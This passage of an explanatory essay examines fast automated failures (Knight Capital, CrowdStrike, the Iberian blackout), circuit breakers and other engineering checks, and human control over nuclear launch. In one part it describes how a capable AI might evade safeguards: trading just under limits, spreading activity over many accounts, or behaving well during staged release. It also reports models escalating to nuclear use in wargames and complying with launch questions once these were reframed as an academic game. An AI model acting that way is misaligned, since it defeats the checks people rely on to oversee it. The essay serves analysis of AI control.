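The pause covered only one market. Buyers were also disappearing for individual shares, and the exchanges had no common rule for dealing with this. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes how only the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast. The regulators suspected that this made matters worse, since sellers could send their orders to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. Some shares in large companies sold for a cent. The circuit breaker for the whole stock market never tripped because it required a fall of at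 least 10 per cent.

People undid some of the harm afterwards. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' pre-crash level. Regulators later introduced rules that pause trading in an individual share on every US exchange.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading. On 1 August 2012, a program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

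1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. The function had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a scheme that was to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.
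3. When the market opened on 1 August, orders for the new scheme turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders that it had already filled.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

From 8.01 a.m., 89 minutes before the serious trouble began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When the market opened, senior employees noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to an order. But their monitoring screen lagged behind events and did not show the limits.

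Knight's technicians detected the problem almost at once. But the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the system kept trading. They made things worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

A crude automatic limit would have done much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit would have tripped in the first second, even if nobody knew Power Peg was the cause.

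The SEC already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind, and one of Knight's own trading groups had a system that shut down when its losses grew too large. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October when it traded on test data by mistake, and had fixed only that fault. So the firm understood the danger but still left out a check it used elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) notes that the later losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. This counts against the idea that self-interest alone makes competent firms install obvious checks, because few firms could have had a stronger interest in doing so.

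### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the innermost part of Windows, where it can monitor almost everything, but where a serious error crashes the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27.

In those 78 minutes, the update reached customers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows computers. TechTarget reports that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but that the outage halted airline services and disrupted health care organisations and government agencies.

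The update was a file of patterns for the software to match. It called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software had never needed to check it. The new file required that check, which made the software read past the end of the list and crash Windows.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the fault got through several layers of testing. The tests accepted anything in the 21st place. A separate program that checked each file before release was built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply 21 pieces. The checking program and the file relied on the same false definition, so this was a common-cause failure.

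CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was fairly quick for a human response. This protected computers that came online later but did little for those that had already crashed. The recommended repair was simple, but TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that somebody had to carry it out by hand on each computer unless an organisation could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

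CrowdStrike had a good check but didn't apply it to this file. It already released new versions of its main software gradually, first to its own staff and then to volunteers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It treated pattern files differently because they were meant to respond quickly to new attacks. Since the accident, it has released pattern files in stages too, and customers can choose when to receive them.

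### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel, which blamed many interacting causes, including poor voltage control. Voltage in a grid is a little like pressure in a water pipe, and can damage equipment if it rises too high.

Power stations and solar plants have devices that disconnect them when the voltage passes a set limit. That afternoon the voltage rose and some plants disconnected. Several had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists the settings of these devices as one of the root causes. Small solar installations also contributed. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds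 light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, manufacturers' data showed that many of these installations' inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had switched off because of high voltage.

Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries. The cascade took about 90 seconds. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

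In the half-hour before the blackout, the grid began to oscillate, and operators steadied it with steps that also raised the voltage. Once the cascade began, they had no time to do anything useful. An automatic defence did act in time, by disconnecting groups of customers, but engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of power. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, because the lines then carry less current.

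Isolation worked much better. Protective devices disconnected the power lines to France within seconds, and TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records only brief disturbances in a small area of south-western France. Lines from France and Morocco then helped operators restart the Spanish grid.

### Checks that fit inside a few seconds

Engineers have six main ways to limit the harm when people would respond too late.

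| Check | How it works | Everyday example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A rule halts a process when a measurement passes a limit | A fuse box | It stops useful activity along with the harmful kind |
| Limit on size or rate | The system can't do more than a set amount at once, or in a given time | A daily limit on cash withdrawals | Large, urgent and legitimate jobs take longer |
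| Staged release | A few users get a change first, and the rest get it later if nothing goes wrong | A restaurant chain tries a new dish in one branch | Most users wait for an improvement they may need |
| Isolation | Barriers stop a fault in one part from reaching the others | Fire doors | Each part needs its own reserves, and the parts can't help one another as easily |
| Reversible action | People can undo the result for some time afterwards | A shop's returns policy | Nobody can fully rely on the result until that time is over |
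| Advance delegation | Someone has authority to act under stated conditions without asking again | Written instructions to a babysitter | Nobody weighs the special circumstances of the case |

A **circuit breaker** is fast because it halts activity at a preset limit, without waiting for anyone to understand the problem. Its designers must therefore choose the limit well. The breaker for the whole US stock market didn't trip during the 2010 flash crash because its limit was too loose. A limit that is too tight may cause the panic it is supposed to stop. China introduced a breaker for its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because investors were rushing to sell before it tripped.

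A breaker also works only if stopping is safe. A market can close for five seconds without much harm, but a grid needs its generators to keep running. Each plant that disconnected in Spain did so to protect its equipment, as designed, but together the disconnections brought down the grid.

**Limits on size and rate** give people more time. If staff need *T* minutes to stop a faulty system, and the firm can survive a loss of *H*, the system must not be able to lose more than *H/T* a minute. For a loss of $50 million and a delay of 45 minutes, the limit is about $1.1 million a minute. Knight lost money about nine times as fast. These limits fail when a single action, such as launching a missile, can do too much harm even at a low rate. They can also fail if they apply to each program separately, because a thousand programs that share a mistake can together do too much harm while each stays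 within its own limit.

**Staged release** would have made the CrowdStrike accident much smaller. If the company had first sent the file to one in every thousand of the computers that later crashed, about 8,500 would have failed. Crashes on that scale would have been obvious, and the company could have stopped the release before the other computers crashed. Rarer faults are harder to catch this way, because a fault that crashes one computer in 10,000 has about a 43 per cent chance of not appearing among 8,500.

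A gradual release is also useless unless the change is tested along the way. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days. But the scheme that used the code didn't start until 1 August, so the gradual installation gave no evidence of how the code would behave.

**Isolation** protected France, but it can't stop a fault that is already on both sides of the barrier. CrowdStrike's update disabled separate airlines and hospitals, often on different continents, that had little in common except a supplier. Isolating companies from each other protects them much less if they all rent the same AI model.

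**Reversible actions** leave the most room for error, because people can take as long as they need to understand what happened. Exchanges could cancel trades in 2010 because a share trade is an entry in a record. But they had to set a cutoff for which trades to cancel, and a person who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price was left with the loss. Actions that look reversible sometimes aren't. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file quickly, but a crashed computer couldn't easily receive the correction. Nobody can make a secret private again once it is public, or bring back the people who died in accidents during the Iberian blackout.

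**Advance delegation** can give authority to a machine or to a person. If Knight had written a rule beforehand letting anyone on duty disconnect the system once unexplained positions passed a certain sum, its technicians could have acted in a minute or two and looked for the cause later. But whoever writes the instructions has to foresee the circumstances. The fund manager in 2010 also delegated in advance when he set a program to sell according to volume, but he didn't include a limit on price.

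### Human judgement made in advance

All of these methods still depend on human judgement. Somebody has to decide that a five-second pause is long enough, that a $2 million limit is low enough, or that France should lose its connection to Spain before it loses its own grid. People can make these decisions in advance, with time to consult experts and argue. This is often an improvement, because a person who has a minute to judge an alarm may do no better than a well-chosen rule and may also be prone to automation bias.

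But people who judge in advance don't have the facts of the case. The people who set up Spain's automatic disconnections knew a lot about electricity, but they couldn't know which emergency would come. Rules also need maintenance. Knight's unused function was safe in 2003 but dangerous after 2005, because someone changed the program around it and nobody rechecked it.

An advance rule also can't be persuaded, whereas a superhuman machine may be able to talk a human supervisor into almost anything. A simple limit enforced by separate equipment that the machine cannot alter, such as a fuse, will work equally well however clever the machine is. This is probably the best argument that people could keep very fast and very capable systems under some control.

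However, the four accidents involved faults, whereas a capable system might have a reason to get round a safeguard. If a breaker trips when a price moves by 5 per cent, the system can move the price by 4.9 per cent and wait. It could also spread its activity over many accounts, or behave well through the first stages of a release. Designers can respond by keeping some limits secret, measuring total effects as well as single actions and, above all, withholding the means to do great harm. A payment system with access to only $1 million can't lose more than that, even if it works out the rules.

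Whether advance delegation amounts to sole control also depends on how much the system can do. Nobody can stop a fast system during the few seconds in which it acts, so a human who is formally on the loop is really out of it. The system is still under checks if its action affects only one car or one region, or if people can undo it the next day. But if the action is irreversible and affects everyone, the system has sole control for those few seconds, even though a committee spent years on its instructions and can rewrite them afterwards.

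### Flash war

War is the hardest case, because two sets of machines would act against each other. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war". The two sides' automatic systems would respond to each other faster than people could follow, and turn a small incident into a battle that neither government chose.

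Two harmless rules can produce such a spiral. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook on flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $23 million. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at about 1.2706 times the first one's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

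A price that starts at $100 passes $23 million after about 52 rounds. The sellers' software changed the price once a day, so they had weeks to notice, and an absurd price hurt nobody. Military systems that responded once a second would get through 52 rounds in less than a minute. Real forces would run out of missiles long before they escalated that far, but they could start a war in the first few rounds.

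Russell made a similar point in his debate with Pinker. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, he predicts that AI will make war so fast that human generals "won't even have time to think". He compares them with Iraqi commanders in the first Gulf War, who couldn't respond as fast as the US Army made decisions. Pinker repeated his objection that smarter machines needn't compete with us, but in war people build machines to compete with the other side's.

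The Gulf War is also an imperfect comparison, because the American commanders who overwhelmed Iraq were people. It shows that speed is an advantage, but not that anyone must hand decisions to a machine to get it. Much of war is still slow, since ships take days to cross an ocean and armies take weeks to assemble. The danger is greatest in air defence, cyberattacks and fights between drones, where seconds matter, and in whatever those fights might set off. Even a nuclear attack would probably leave leaders some minutes to respond.

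Rival countries can't easily install a circuit breaker like the one in Chicago. The Chicago exchange had authority over everyone who traded there, and everyone could see the price that triggered a pause. The pause also stopped buyers and sellers at the same instant, so nobody lost by obeying it. Two countries on the edge of war have no authority above them and keep their systems secret. Whichever pauses first may give the other a few seconds to attack unopposed.

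Suppose that if both sides pause, each avoids a loss of 1, and that a side that pauses alone suffers a loss of 20. If a government thinks that the other side will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worthwhile only if

q × 1 > (1 − q) × 20

which requires *q* to be above about 95 per cent. The numbers are invented, but two hostile governments will rarely trust each other that much, and they couldn't verify a pause within seconds. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* adds that generals may have to defer constantly to AI, or put it in charge, to avoid giving the enemy a decisive advantage.

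Rivals can still agree on precautions beforehand. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft. Such agreements are too slow to check a decision made in seconds, but they keep forces further apart and so allow more time to decide. A government can also limit its own weapons without the other side's consent, for example by letting them fire only within a defined area and only a set number of times before an officer has to approve more.

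A price limit set by one of the textbook sellers would have been enough to stop the escalation. If the more expensive seller had refused to go above $200, the cheaper one would have stayed just below that. A one-sided limit is less reliable in war, because an enemy may keep shooting after the other side has stopped. But it would help in the case Scharre worries about most, where neither government wants the fight.

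### Do any decisions have to be both instant and worldwide?

Defenders of checks and balances can reply that hardly any decision must be both immediate and global. Airbags and the protective devices on power lines have to act at once, but each affects only a small area. Decisions that affect the whole world, such as whether to approve a vaccine or sign a treaty, usually allow weeks or years for argument. If urgent decisions can be kept separate from global ones, no machine has to be given the dangerous power to make instant decisions for the whole world.

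The four accidents support this claim fairly well, because none of the jobs involved required a single decision that took effect everywhere at once. The fund manager did not need to sell $4.1 billion of contracts in twenty minutes. Knight could have traded just as profitably with a limit on unexplained positions. CrowdStrike's customers needed protection against new attacks within hours, but they didn't all need it in the same hour. The protective devices in Spain had to act in a fraction of a second, but each controlled only one plant or line.

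Defence against a self-spreading computer attack is a harder test. In January 2003 a program called Slammer spread so quickly that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had reached about 90 per cent of the world's vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 of them. No committee could have met in that time, and a defence tested in one country first would have come too late for the others.

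Even so, the owner of each network could have blocked the attack with a rule of its own, and many did so within hours, so the defence didn't require a single worldwide decision. A wrong rule would have harmed only the network that used it. This suggests that designers could let a machine act instantly within a small area, but require anything that takes effect worldwide to spread slowly enough for people to stop it. Some attacks would do more damage before the defence caught up, but for ordinary attacks the trade-off is probably worthwhile.

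The principle is hard to apply when local decisions aren't independent. Thousands of solar inverters in Spain acted separately, but many had similar settings and switched off together. If a million copies of one AI model each control a small thing, a flaw in the model can have the same result as a single worldwide command, even though nobody designed a system with worldwide reach. Companies could reduce this risk by using different models or updating copies at different times, but both cost money and neither helps with a flaw that all the copies already have.

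Engineers can usually avoid instant global decisions, at least in civilian life, but they won't necessarily do so. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages but its pattern files all at once because the files' usefulness depended on speed, and customers pay for speed in many other products too. In civilian industries, a regulator can impose the same delay on every competitor, as US regulators did when they made all the exchanges pause together. Governments preparing for war have no such regulator, and one that slows down its own weapons can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

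## Have governments kept machines out of nuclear launch decisions?

Of the decisions people already make, whether to launch nuclear weapons comes closest to control over humanity's fate. Since about 1960, when missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes, leaders of nuclear-armed governments have had little time to make that decision. A leader who waits for proof of an attack may lose the means to retaliate, but launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war.

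As far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed government still leaves launch decisions to a person, which supports the view that nobody would give a machine sole control. But that person relies on information that machines collect and has only a few minutes to judge it. The Soviet Union also built a system that could order a launch after its leaders died.

### From sensor to launch

No government publishes a full timetable for a nuclear launch decision, but former American officers have described the American one in some detail. The times below are approximate and assume a land-based missile that takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States.

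| Step | What happens | Minutes | What is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites see the heat of the rocket engines | 1 | Nearly everything |
| Warning | Computers work out the missile's path, and duty officers check the result | 2–3 | The calculation |
| Assessment | Radars look for the missile, and commanders confer | 3–5 | The tracking |
| Leader's decision | The president hears the options and chooses | Up to 10 | Nothing |
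| Launch | Officers authenticate the order, and crews turn their keys | 2–5 | Sending the order and guiding the missiles |

The longest times add up to 24 minutes, which leaves a little to spare. But suppose a submarine near the coast fires a missile that lands in 12 minutes. The other steps take at least 8 minutes, so the president has at most 4 to decide. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have even less time. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, discusses these limits in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he thinks hypersonic missiles and better radar evasion could cut decision time to three minutes.

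A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack doesn't have to retaliate before the enemy's missiles land. American submarines at sea could strike back hours or days later. The pressure to launch quickly comes mostly from missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. So governments partly control how long they have to decide, because they choose which weapons to rely on.

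### Three false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland mistook the Moon rising over Norway for a Soviet missile attack. Orlando writes that the warning gave a 99.9 per cent probability of attack. The Moon's echoes took about two and a half seconds to return, compared with a few hundredths of a second for a missile within range, but nobody had programmed the computer to reject late echoes. Officers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, also knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack seem less likely. Staff at the station explained the mistake before NORAD informed the president. Later accounts differ on how alarmed the commanders were.

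On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from an exercise scenario that had somehow reached the live displays. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, found that their sensors had detected no missiles, and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

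In a well-known story, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about to call the president when the aide rang again to say it was a false alarm. Some historians think this happened in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused false warnings. Books often date the call to the 1979 incident, but that alarm came later in the morning.

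The most famous case involves Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983. His computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he thought a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing.

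Historians dispute how close this came to war. Orlando writes that standard procedure required Petrov to report the launch, and that his superiors would then almost certainly have ordered retaliation. In Orlando's account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by ignoring the procedure and doing nothing. But Petrov himself said he telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on the satellites' evidence alone. If Podvig is right, Petrov was an important check on a launch, and the leaders above him were another.

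Petrov and the NORAD officers all reasoned that an attack was unlikely before the alarm sounded. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any day is *a*, that the system detects every attack, and that it gives a false alarm on a share *f* of other days. The chance that an alarm is real is then about

a / (a + f)

If *a* is one in a million and *f* is one in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even if the sensor is excellent at spotting missiles.

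A program can make this calculation too, and a modern language model with access to the news would know where Khrushchev was, so these incidents don't prove that only a person could have avoided disaster. They do show the value of evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm, and of someone with the authority to doubt it. The incidents may also make people look more reliable than they are, because historians can study only the alarms that people survived.

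### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. People often call it the "dead hand". Most of what outsiders know comes from former officers and from writers who interviewed them, notably Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, and David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* appeared in 2009. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
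2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If it finds explosions and has lost contact with the leaders, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to act, they launch command rockets. These fly over the country and transmit orders that can fire the surviving missiles without help from local crews.

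According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how it works today, or whether the officers are still part of it.

Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader with an uncertain warning had to fire at once or wait and risk dying before giving the order. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate if the attack was real. This may be why the Soviet government kept it secret, since the system could reassure Soviet leaders even if it couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about it.

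Perimeter is a form of advance delegation, and it comes closer to sole control than anything else governments are known to have built. If the usual description is right, it also supports the argument that people keep a check on the machine, because even planners preparing for the destruction of their own government wanted a human to make the final choice. But the officers in the bunker would have to judge the situation during a nuclear war, with nobody to ask and little information beyond what the system gave them.

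### The case for an automatic response

In 2019 the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a similar system, based on AI, that would automatically carry out responses chosen in advance. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to decide. Orlando identifies certain retaliation as the main advantage of a dead hand. It would strike back even if an attack destroyed part of the command system, so an enemy would have less reason to attack.

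Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, cited in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may also be more credible because they reduce human control. If a person controls the launch, an enemy can hope that they will hesitate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automatic launch could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. It also says that AI might make more rational decisions than people do.

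Orlando rejects the idea. He draws on the Cold War strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, who thought that deterrence needs time, communication and a chance to reconsider. Automatic retaliation removes all three. He adds that AI handles unfamiliar situations badly and lacks the fear and doubt that have made people cautious. For example, he says an AI system can be defeated by the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Programs now solve many of those puzzles, but a nuclear attack would still be unlike anything an AI system had encountered.

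He also concedes that no ban on automatic launch could be certain to hold, and that an enemy who suspects an automatic response may be less likely to attack. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that AI in launch decisions would bring nuclear powers no security benefit. He would do better to say that the benefit is smaller than the risk.

Suppose a country faces a one in 500 chance of nuclear attack each year, and a dead hand would halve that chance. If an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if it would fire by mistake less than once in a thousand years. Its owners would need 3,000 years of operation without an accident to show this by the 3/n rule for testing, and many of those years would have to include crises. Both starting figures are guesses, but no plausible figures would make the test practical.

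A system like Perimeter would be less prone to false alarms than a warning radar. None of the three alarms above would have met its conditions, because no bomb had exploded. However, its two main conditions are not independent safeguards, because a single event could meet both (a common-cause failure). If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in a capital, the sensors would detect the explosion, which might also kill the leaders and so cut off contact with them.

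Submarines at sea are a safer way to guarantee retaliation than a dead hand, since an enemy would struggle to find and destroy them all. The case for an American dead hand is therefore rather weak. It is stronger for a country with a small arsenal that an enemy could destroy in one strike.

### What governments have promised

In 2021 a US commission on AI recommended that countries affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, proposed such a pledge that year. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff replied, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" Pinker had much the same reaction to the idea of an all-powerful machine. McGuire says the pledge got into the 2022 US nuclear policy partly because the officials were busy with more pressing concerns.

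The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the main commitments. These are the important words.

| Who and when | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | A working paper for a treaty conference |
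| US and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A sentence about a meeting between leaders |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | US law, but phrased as a statement of policy |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | A national report |

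None of these is a treaty, so a government could abandon its policy without breaking international law, and Congress can change its statement. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who speaks alongside McGuire, says of the 2024 statement, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He still counts it as a win, because both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. The Trump administration repeated the American pledge in May 2026.

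India and Pakistan have made similar statements. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary said nuclear decisions would remain under human control. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate repeated the principle at the United Nations in October. The Arms Control Association lists no commitment from North Korea or from Israel, which doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

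The UN General Assembly has gone further than these pledges, though its resolutions aren't binding. In 2025 it demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the First Committee approved the resolution that November by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly then approved it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents, which include six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

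Four of those six had publicly accepted some form of human control over nuclear weapons, or did so soon afterwards. The resolution covers whole command systems, which include much more than the decision to launch, so a government could support human control and still object to this text. But the vote shows that the major nuclear powers prefer to set their own terms for that control.

Countries also use the same words to mean different things. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

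Later meetings in 2026 did little to settle this. A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On 4 December, 75 countries that have joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference where the call was made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

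### Machines that inform the decision

A government can keep a promise that a person will decide while relying on a machine for the information behind the decision. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar reports, estimates that an attack is 95 per cent likely, and recommends two responses. A president who picks one has kept human control over the decision, but the system has done most of the analysis behind it.

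The US–China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, British and French text also requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" that decision, so it extends to warning and analysis. It doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, so an officer who only glances at a screen would count as involved.

McGuire thinks that people who want no AI at all in nuclear command are "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), Rana Agahi of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes how it could do this. American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.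 Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor. Tools like these might have caught the errors of 1960 and 1983 within seconds.

Agahi warns, however, that detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means. A missile could be a test, an accident or the start of a war, and telling them apart requires political judgement. Automation bias is a danger here too, because a tool that removes nine in ten false alarms would make each remaining alarm more believable. Its users would need to know what kinds of error it still makes.

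The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* focuses more on the dangers before any launch. The US military has developed plans to stop enemy missiles on the ground through cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes, and AI could help it predict when to act. The magazine reports that Rhombus Power's system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That figure means little without knowing what the system predicted, because anyone can be right most of the time by predicting that nothing unusual will happen tomorrow. Rhombus says its system once helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

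Better tracking of missiles and submarines could create a different danger, even if no AI system has any part in ordering a launch. A government that fears an enemy can find all its weapons has more reason to fire early or to automate its response.

It's hard to tell how far this has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through an AI-supported network includes links to nuclear command. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though some work to protect nuclear networks from hackers continued.

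### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

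At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each model had 14 chances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
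| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, which Payne's main text attributes to the accident rule, although some of his footnotes describe them as the model's choice. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be only a threat, the other backed down about a quarter of the time.

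Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look cautious.

These results are a poor guide to what a model would do in a real crisis. There were only 21 games, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time. The countries were fictional, the models were sometimes told that an opportunity might not come again, and the game rewarded winning. No humans played the same game for comparison. Payne writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions."

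The findings matter more for advice. If a model never suggests a concession, an officer who asks it for options may overlook that choice. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb the island and chose a blockade and negotiation. The chiefs' advice was bad, but Kennedy had other advisers and nearly two weeks to decide.

A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes isn't much of a safeguard either. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when researchers asked them directly whether to launch, but all nine models tested took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

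### Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks

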